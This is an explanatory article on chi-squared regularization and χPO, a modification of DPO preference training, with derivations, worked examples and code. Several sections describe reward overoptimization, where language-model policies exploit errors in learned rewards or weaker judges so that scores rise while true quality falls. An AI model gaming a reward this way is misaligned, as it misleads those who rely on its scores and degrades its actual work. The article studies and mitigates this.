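# Chi-squared regularization and chi-squared preference optimization

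## What goes wrong when a language model is trained on preferences with a KL penalty?

Chi-squared regularization limits how far a language model moves from its starting point during training on human preferences. The training needs some limit because the measure of quality it optimizes is only an estimate. The standard limit is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the original model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this penalty is too weak. They proposed the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a model starts to favour responses the original model almost never gave. They built it into a training method called chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which changes one line of an existing method, direct preference optimization (DPO).

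### Preference data and the penalized objective

Preference training uses a set of comparisons. For each one, a developer takes a prompt $x$, draws two responses from an existing model, and asks a person (or another model) which is better. The existing model is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it usually already follows instructions. Each comparison records the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. The model in training, called the policy $\pi$, starts as a copy of the reference model. A policy gives a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

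People disagree, and the same person can choose differently on different days. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, handles this by supposing that every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that only the gap between two rewards affects the choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

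Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73 percent chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88 percent chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model $\hat r$, choosing the one under which the recorded choices are most probable. Then they train the policy to maximize

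$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log z(x,y)\big], \qquad z(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $z$ is the density ratio, which is 1 for a response whose probability has not changed and 2 for one that has become twice as likely. The average of $\log z$ over the new policy's responses is the reverse KL divergence, called "reverse" because the average is not over the reference model's responses. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

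### From the objective to DPO

RLHF in this form needs a separate reward model and then a reinforcement learning run that keeps sampling from the policy. DPO uses the KL penalty to avoid both.

First, the penalized objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With a little algebra the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi_r$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi_r$ itself.

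Next, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Read in this direction, the equation assigns to any policy the reward for which that policy would be optimal, called its implicit reward. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute for a language model because it involves a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt.

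Finally, put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the gap between two rewards matters there, so the awkward constant cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on nothing but the policy, the reference model and the recorded comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log z(x,y_w) - \beta \log z(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset.

Suppose that, for one pair of responses, the reference model gives the preferred response probability 0.01 and the rejected one 0.04, and training has so far moved both to 0.02. (A real response of a few hundred words is vastly less probable, but the arithmetic is the same.) The density ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69. At $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit rewards are 0.069 and −0.069, a gap of 0.139, so the policy's implied probability that a person prefers the first response is $\sigma(0.139)$,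 or 53.5 percent. The loss is 0.626, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when both ratios were 1.

Doubling one response's probability and halving the other's barely changes the prediction. To reach 90 percent, the gap must grow to $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, which at this $\beta$ means that the preferred response's density ratio must exceed the rejected response's by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. The preferred response cannot have a probability above 1, so its ratio can contribute at most a factor of 100. The rest must come from pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, and the loss on this pair does not constrain how the probabilities of other responses change.

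### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model fitted to a finite set of noisy comparisons will overrate some responses, and a policy trained to maximize its score will tend to produce them. This leads to overoptimization, where true quality falls while the learned reward, or in DPO's case the training objective, keeps improving. Unlike ordinary overfitting, overoptimization may not show up on held-out comparisons, because those also come from the reference model, while the trained policy now produces different responses.

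*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. The reference model gives the first two 49 percent of the time each and the third 2 percent. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores the third highest. The reward model looks sound on the reference model's usual output because it ranks the two common responses correctly. The reference model's average quality is 0.743. As the weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty shrinks, the optimal policy shifts its probability to the third response, and with no penalty left, average quality is 0.4.

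The formula for $\pi_r$ weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so overrating a response by 0.5 at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies its weight by $e^5$, about 148. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves more generally that the gap between training on the true reward and training on an estimate grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\beta$.

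Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took the first careful measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the policies with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell as optimization continued. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve $d(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants.

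Most of those runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and his co-authors added one, it acted like early stopping. The gold score levelled off sooner, and at any given KL divergence it was no higher than without the penalty. They warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

DPO suffers in the same way, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, had GPT-4 judge the results, and found the same rise and fall in quality. Runs with a weak penalty were at their best after 25 percent of the data, and further training made the summaries worse. Larger models degraded less. For DPO, neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the implicit reward picked out the preferred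 response predicted very well how good the model's writing was. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still treats it as a known defect of DPO that continued training can leave a model worse than the one it started from.

Newer kinds of reward have not removed the problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a weaker language model to score each answer against a checklist. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge is also imperfect, but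 a constant bias could not make its score fall while the weaker judge's score rose.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks drops the KL term altogether. The paper describes the term as a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage a faulty reward can do by limiting how far the policy can move from the reference policy, but does not correct the reward.

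### Coverage

The faults are not spread evenly over the possible responses. Suppose the reference model gives some response once in 100,000 samples. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons on that prompt holds 20,000 responses, and there is an 82 percent chance that this one is not among them. Whatever score the reward model gives it is an extrapolation from other responses. Coverage is the term for how well the data represent the responses that a given policy would produce, and data sampled from one model cover its common responses well and its rare ones badly. (Theorists put a number on this, the concentrability coefficient.)

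Poor coverage matters more as optimization proceeds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the same sequence for human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checkers. High scores correlate with real quality early in training, but strong optimization then pushes the policy toward outputs that are rare in the evaluator's training data.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if the best responses never appear in the comparisons, the DPO loss contains no explicit signal to make them more likely. Yet DPO can also raise the probability of a response that isn't in the data. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) give an example with three possible responses and two comparisons, both between the first two responses, with each preferred once. An implicit reward gap of zero between those two fits this data best. A policy that splits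 its probability evenly between them achieves that gap, and so, in the limit, does a policy that puts all its probability on the third response, which is in neither comparison.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how much optimization a dataset can support in an idealized model where rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than to pick the best of $2M$ draws, which beats the average by about $\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$ standard deviations. Separately, limiting the KL divergence to at most $K$ caps the gain at $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The achievable gain therefore grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, and letting $K$ grow faster than $\log M$ only adds a risk of overoptimization.

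They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and without label noise the predicted curve accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation. A plain $\log M$ fits nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact square root is less certain than the slowness of the growth. If the law is right, those 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only about 40 percent. (The tests chose among sampled responses or reweighted them, without training a policy.)

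### Missing information or wasteful algorithms?

Huang and colleagues ask why training goes wrong when a model learns only from a fixed, offline dataset. The comparisons may lack the necessary information, in which case no change of algorithm can help, or they may contain it but existing algorithms use it badly.

The first explanation has some merit. Methods that collect fresh comparisons during training suffer less from overoptimization, and Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show why they should have an advantage. For a simplified class of policies, they prove that any offline method restricted to pairs from the initial model needs, in the worst case, on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error and $C$ grows as coverage worsens. A version of DPO that samples new pairs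 from each updated policy needs only about $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, the offline method needs $10{,}000\,C$ comparisons and this version of DPO needs less than $5\,C$.

But DPO can also fail when the data cover every response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses, unlimited comparisons and exact minimization of the loss. Depending on how often each pair appears in the data, DPO can still learn a reward that favors worse responses over better ones.

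An offline method may never find an excellent response that is missing from its data, but missing data doesn't explain why the method would come to prefer a bad response. An algorithm could score a policy lower when the data contain less evidence about it, a principle known as pessimism. Results from offline reinforcement learning theory suggest that such an algorithm can compete with any policy the data cover well. Huang and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are probably responsible for much of the problem. They argue that the KL penalty, which developers have relied on for pessimism, provides too little of it.

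## What does a chi-squared penalty do that a KL penalty does not?

Both penalties depend only on the density ratios $z$. The KL penalty averages $\log z$ over the policy's responses, while the chi-squared divergence averages a square over the reference model's responses. For a single prompt, Huang and colleagues define it as

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big],$$

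and with many prompts they average over them. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. While every ratio stays close to 1, the two divergences nearly coincide, because a Taylor expansion of the KL divergence also gives half the average of $(z-1)^2$. They separate once some ratio grows large.

### Conventions

Many papers leave out the half. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, do so, and their values are therefore twice as large. Huang and colleagues also use a version with no square in it, the average density ratio under the policy. To see how it relates to the definition above, expand the square. The average of $z$ under the reference model is 1, and weighting a reference-model average by $z$ turns it into an average under the policy, so

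$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[z^2] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[z] - 1, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi[z] = 1 + 2 D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The average ratio $C^\pi$ is the concentrability coefficient, which theorists use to measure coverage. It is 1 for the reference model and 50 for a policy that always gives the same response, one that the reference model gives 2 percent of the time.

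Subtracting $\beta C^\pi$ from the reward has the same effect on training as subtracting $2\beta D_{\chi^2}$, because the two penalties differ only by a constant, which doesn't change which policy is best. The choice of convention therefore only rescales $\beta$, but the same value of $\beta$ can give penalties of different strength in different papers.

The identity also shows how the two divergences compare. The logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

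$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log z] \le \log \mathbb{E}_\pi[z] = \log\big(1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out properties of Rényi divergences that imply the same inequality. Rényi divergences are a family indexed by a number called the order, and the divergence never falls as the order rises. The KL divergence is the limit at order 1, and $\log C^\pi$ is the divergence of order 2.

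A small chi-squared divergence therefore guarantees a small KL divergence. The converse fails badly.

### Which changes are expensive

Suppose the reference model gives a response with probability $p$ and the policy gives it with probability $q$. That response contributes $q \log(q/p)$ to the KL divergence and $(q-p)^2/2p$ to the chi-squared divergence.

| Change in the response's probability | Density ratio | Added to KL | Added to chi-squared |
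|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 2 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 1% to 10% | 10 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 10% | 100 | 0.46 | 4.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 10% | 100,000 | 1.15 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 20% to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Making a one-in-a-million response common produces only about five times as much KL divergence as raising a 1 percent response to the same level, but about 12,000 times as much chi-squared divergence. As the fifth row shows, the policy can make a very rare response a hundred times likelier with almost no penalty, provided that the response stays rare. When $q$ is much larger than $p$, the chi-squared term is roughly $qz/2$, so it is large only for a response that was rare under the reference model and that the policy now gives often. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the KL penalty on a response as growing linearly in $\log z$ and the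 chi-squared penalty as growing exponentially in it.

Lowering a response's probability adds little to either penalty. For ratios below 1, $(z-1)^2$ is at most 1, so all such reductions together add at most one half to the chi-squared divergence. The removed probability can go to responses that are already common. For example, a policy that drops the worse half of the reference model's responses and doubles the probability of the rest has a chi-squared divergence of 0.5 and a KL divergence of 0.69. Training can therefore suppress bad responses with little penalty under either divergence. The two differ in how much they penalize replacing those responses with ones the reference model almost never gave.

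### How reward errors carry over to the new policy

The best argument for a chi-squared penalty is that the chi-squared divergence measures how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes.

Let $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r^*(y)$ be the error of the learned reward on a response. Write $\bar e$ for its mean and $s$ for its standard deviation over the reference model's responses. An equal error on every response does no harm, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The danger is that the policy moves towards responses with above-average error. The resulting change in the mean error is

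$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)(e - \bar e)\big].$$

Subtracting $\bar e$ on the right is harmless because $z-1$ averages to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-squares, which gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e]\big| \le s\,\sqrt{2 D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

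Preference data give information about $s$ because both responses in each comparison come from the reference model. If the learned reward accurately predicts the reward gaps between such pairs, $s$ is small, even though the error on some rare response may be enormous. Huang and colleagues prove a version of the inequality for reward gaps and use it to prove their guarantee.

It follows that the policy's true improvement over the reference model is at least its improvement under the learned reward minus $s\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}}$. Maximizing that difference is therefore a form of pessimism. (Laidlaw and colleagues obtain a similar bound from the correlation between a proxy reward and the true one.)

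The inequality is tight when the errors are proportional to $z-1$, which means that the policy has moved towards exactly the responses that the reward model overrates. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that no method that samples from the reference model and scores the samples with an imperfect reward model can always avoid this worst case. If the reward model's mean squared error on those samples is $\varepsilon^2$, then for any such method and any attainable coverage level $C \geq 16$, there is a problem on which the method's true reward is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ lower than that of some policy with concentrability at most $C$.

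The KL divergence has no comparable inequality. Suppose the reward model is exactly right except on a single one-in-a-million response, which it overrates by 1,000. The variance of the error is $1{,}000^2 \times 10^{-6} = 1$, so $s$ is 1. If the policy then gives that response 5 percent of the time, the mean error rises to 50, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.5 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The chi-squared divergence is about 1,250, so the inequality limits the change in mean error to $\sqrt{2{,}500} = 50$, which matches the actual change.

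More extreme cases are easy to build. If a response with probability $10^{-12}$ has an error of one million, $s$ is again 1. If the policy gives that response once in a thousand times, the mean error is 1,000 and the KL divergence is 0.02. No function of $s$ and the KL divergence alone can bound the mean error.

KL does give a bound if one knows more about the errors. If they follow a normal distribution, the mean error can change by at most $s\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$, the same formula that Aouad and colleagues use for the gain from optimizing normally distributed rewards. If the errors lie in a range of width $B$, the limit is $B\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, by Pinsker's inequality. In the first example, $B$ is 1,000 and the limit is about 500, ten times the actual damage. More data from the reference model may shrink $s$ without shrinking $B$, because the largest error may be on a response that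 the data never include.

### Heavy-tailed reward error

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formalized this weakness for unbounded rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$, written $\bar F(t)$, falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$, as it does for power laws but not for normal distributions. They proved that if the reference model's rewards have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

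The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability that the reward exceeds it to $c/t$. Each of those responses has a reward above $t$, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/\bar F(t))$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so this bound goes to zero as $t$ increases. For example, let $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, $c = 10$ and $t = 10^6$. The reward then exceeds the threshold in one of every 100,000 responses from the new policy. The policy's average reward is at least 10 higher, and its KL divergence is about 0.0003.

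If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, these policies end up no better than the reference model, however high their score. Kwa and his co-authors call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, which presents the same theorem, adds that the failure could be hard to detect because such a policy behaves like the reference model in almost every sample. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Whether training produces one depends on the training dynamics, and Kwa and his co-authors think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow without limit.

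A chi-squared penalty solves the problem if the error has finite variance, by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument. The construction above has a chi-squared divergence of roughly $c^2/(2t^2\bar F(t))$. With $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, this grows in proportion to $t$ and reaches 50 million in the example. But with the heavier tail $\bar F(t) = t^{-1.5}$, whose variance is infinite, the divergence falls towards zero as $t$ rises, and the chi-squared penalty fails just as the KL penalty does. The blog post notes that models of financial returns often have infinite variance. It also suggests capping the density ratio directly or using a bounded reward as other remedies.

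Zhang and colleagues give a sharper bound for tails that are heavy but lighter than any power law, where $\bar F(t)$ falls like $e^{-t^\theta}$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The gain in average reward is then at most of the order of $(\log C^\pi + \text{constant})^{1/\theta}$. For $\theta = 1/2$, this is the square of a logarithm, far below the Cauchy–Schwarz bound when the divergence is large.

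Whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors is another matter. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. So did a smaller reward model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens, though Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that would fool Starling. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and it was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would cost 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain in average reward of roughly 0.02. A search of this kind covers a tiny part of the space, but on this evidence heavy tails are probably not what causes the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is dependence between error and true quality, which their positive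 result for light tails assumes away. (They prove that if the two are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.)

The case for the chi-squared penalty still holds despite this finding, because it doesn't require heavy tails in the strict sense. If the first example is scaled down so that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the error on the one-in-a-million response is 1, the standard deviation of the error is 0.001. Moving 5 percent of the probability to that response still produces a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and the mean error rises to 0.05, which is still 50 times the standard deviation.

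### The optimal policy under each penalty

Under a KL penalty the best policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. For the chi-squared penalty, write the whole objective as an average over the reference model's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[z\,\hat r - \tfrac{\beta}{2}(z-1)^2\Big], \qquad \text{subject to } \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[z] = 1 \text{ and } z \ge 0.$$

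A Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, one constant per prompt, enforces the first constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each $z$ to zero gives $\hat r - \beta(z-1) - \mu = 0$, or $z = 1 + (\hat r - \mu)/\beta$. Where this is negative, the best permitted value is zero. With $\lambda = \mu - \beta$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\Big\},$$

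where $\lambda(x)$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. The density ratio rises in a straight line with the reward and is zero below a threshold. If no response falls below the threshold, $\mu$ is simply the reference model's average reward, and a response's ratio is 1 plus its advantage over that average divided by $\beta$. The same steps with the KL penalty make $\log z$, instead of $z$, linear in the reward.

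It is fairer to compare the two policies with each penalty's $\beta$ set to have the same effect on ordinary responses than at equal $\beta$, since a developer could compensate for a weaker penalty with a larger weight. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have reward 0.6 and half have reward 0.4, and the reward model scores both correctly. The reward model also gives a score of 1 to a worthless response that the reference model produces one time in a million. The table shows how often each optimal policy gives the worthless response.

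| Odds of a 0.6 response over a 0.4 response | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.015% | 0.0005% |
| 99 to 1 | 1.9% | 0.0006% |
| 999 to 1 | 67% | 0.0006% |

In the last row, the KL policy's true average reward is 0.2, down from the reference model's 0.5, while the chi-squared policy's is almost 0.6. $\beta$ would have to fall from about 0.1 to 0.00004 for the chi-squared policy to give the worthless response even 1 percent of the probability.

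If rewards span a range $R$, no response's density ratio can exceed $1 + R/\beta$ under the chi-squared penalty, while under the KL penalty it can approach $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is 21 under the chi-squared penalty and about 485 million under the KL penalty.

The chi-squared policy's caution is a disadvantage if the rare response in the example deserves its score of 1. The KL policy would then be right to favor that response, and the chi-squared policy would miss nearly all of the possible gain. Neither penalty takes into account whether a high score is correct. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) compare upper bounds on the loss from each kind of weighting, for rewards between 0 and 1. They conclude that linear weighting is safer when many responses score near the maximum, but too conservative when high scores are very rare. (They call the first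 case heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues use the term differently.) The example above is closer to the second case, where they recommend exponential weighting, but that advice depends on the rare high scores being mostly right.

DPO works backwards from the policy to the rewards. The threshold at zero prevents this, because every response below it gets a density ratio of zero, whatever its reward. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a KL term to the chi-squared penalty, which keeps every probability above zero.

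## How does χPO change the DPO loss?

χPO comes from the same derivation as DPO but starts from a stronger penalty. The derivation doesn't work for every penalty, though, and it fails for the chi-squared divergence on its own.

### Working backwards from other penalties

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended DPO to a family of penalties called f-divergences. Each f-divergence is the average of $f(z)$ over the reference model's responses, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$ and $z$ is the trained model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. The function $f(z) = z \log z$ gives the reverse KL divergence, and $f(z) = \tfrac12 (z-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence.

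For a single prompt, the best policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(z(x,y))\big],$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to one and none of them being negative. Give the first constraint a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(x)$ and give each response a multiplier $\alpha(x,y) \ge 0$ for the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero then yields

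$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(z(x,y)) + \lambda(x) - \alpha(x,y).$$

The term $\lambda(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ does in DPO. The term $\alpha(x,y)$ is a real obstacle because it differs between responses and nobody can compute it from the policy. But at the optimum it can be nonzero only for a response whose probability is exactly zero (a condition called complementary slackness). If the penalty keeps every probability above zero, $\alpha$ vanishes everywhere. The reward is then $\beta f'(z)$ plus a constant, and the loss for a comparison is

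$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(z_w) - \beta f'(z_l)\big),$$

where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. For the KL penalty $f'(z) = \log z + 1$, the ones cancel, and the result is the DPO loss.

Wang and her co-authors require $f'$ to be invertible and undefined at zero for this to work. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show more precisely that if $f'$ has a limit at zero, finite or infinite, the recipe works exactly when that limit is $-\infty$, and $f$ doesn't need to be convex. The slope of $f$ at zero measures how fast the penalty falls as the policy starts to give a response some probability. If it falls infinitely fast, the best policy gives every response some probability, however bad the response is. If the rate is finite, a low enough reward outweighs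 the drop in penalty, and the best policy gives the response zero probability.

| Penalty | $f(z)$ | $f'(z)$ | $f'$ as $z \to 0$ | $f'$ as $z \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $z \log z$ | $\log z + 1$ | $-\infty$ | grows like $\log z$ |
| Forward KL | $-\log z$ | $-1/z$ | $-\infty$ | approaches 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $z \log z - (z+1)\log\frac{z+1}{2}$ | $\log\frac{2z}{1+z}$ | $-\infty$ | approaches $\log 2$ |
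| Chi-squared | $\tfrac12(z-1)^2$ | $z - 1$ | $-1$ | grows like $z$ |

(The forward KL divergence swaps the roles of the two models, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both with their average.)

Wang and colleagues studied the variety of a model's responses, not overoptimization. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue data and found a trade-off between variety and alignment accuracy. The reverse KL penalty gave the highest accuracy, 67.2 percent, but the least varied responses. The forward KL penalty gave the most varied responses but an accuracy of only 54.3 percent. The Jensen–Shannon penalty came close to reverse KL in both accuracy and variety.

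Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon are even less effective than reverse KL against overoptimization. Their $f'$ levels off at large ratios, so they do less to stop a policy from favouring a response the reference model almost never gave. χPO needs an $f'$ that grows quickly at large $z$ and falls to $-\infty$ at zero, and no row of the table has both properties.

### Why the chi-squared divergence fails on its own

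Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses half the time, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.25$. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, the best policy always gives the better response, so the density ratios are 2 and 0. The formula $\beta f'(z)$ then implies a reward gap of $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, which is half the true gap, and $\alpha$ accounts for the other half.

This policy would be just as optimal if the worse response had a reward of −10, so we can't recover that reward from the policy alone. No other policy could fit the comparisons either. With two equally common responses, the ratios can differ by at most 2, so a loss built from $z - 1$ could never represent a reward gap above 0.5. It would predict that people choose the better response at most 62 percent of the time, when they choose it 73 percent of the time.

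*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) solves the penalized problem for a general strictly convex $f$. The solution has a reward threshold like the chi-squared one whenever $f$ has a finite slope at zero.

### The mixed penalty and the χPO loss

Huang and colleagues repair the chi-squared penalty by adding the KL divergence to it:

$$f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2 + z \log z, \qquad f'(z) = (z - 1) + (\log z + 1) = z + \log z.$$

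χPO replaces DPO's link function, $\log z$, with $\phi(z) = z + \log z$. The link function relates a density ratio $z$ to a reward. As $z$ approaches zero, the logarithm takes $\phi$ to $-\infty$, which the recipe requires. At large ratios the $z$ term dominates, so the penalty has the strength of the chi-squared divergence.

In the two-response example, the best policy under the mixed penalty gives the worse response about 9 percent of the time. The ratios are about 1.83 and 0.17, and $0.25\,(\phi(1.83) - \phi(0.17))$ recovers the true gap of 1, up to rounding.

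Without the factor of one-half in the definition of the chi-squared divergence, the sum of the two divergences would give the link $2z + \log z$.

The full loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\text{clip}_{2R_{\max}}\big[\beta \phi(z_w) - \beta \phi(z_l)\big]\Big),$$

averaged over the dataset. The clip operation replaces any value above $2R_{\max}$ with $2R_{\max}$ and any value below $-2R_{\max}$ with $-2R_{\max}$. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible true reward, on a scale that starts at zero. No true reward gap can exceed $R_{\max}$ in size, so clipping never alters the predictions of a policy that has learned the right rewards. It only affects policies whose implicit rewards are too far apart. Once a pair's gap passes the limit, the pair has no gradient and stops influencing training, even if the policy ranks the two responses the wrong way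 round. A developer doesn't know $R_{\max}$ and has to guess it.

In code, χPO differs only slightly from DPO. The inputs `log_z_w` and `log_z_l` are each response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. `gamma` weights the KL term and equals 1 in the basic method.

```
def dpo_loss(log_z_w, log_z_l, beta):
    gap = beta * (log_z_w - log_z_l)
    return -log_sigmoid(gap)

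def chipo_loss(log_z_w, log_z_l, beta, R_max, gamma=1):
    link = lambda log_z: exp(log_z) + gamma * log_z
    gap = beta * (link(log_z_w) - link(log_z_l))
    gap = clip(gap, -2 * R_max, 2 * R_max)
    return -log_sigmoid(gap)
```

χPO needs no quantity that DPO doesn't already compute. *SquareχPO* (2025), which adapts the method to private and corrupted preference data, writes the two losses in the same form, with only the gap between the responses defined differently.

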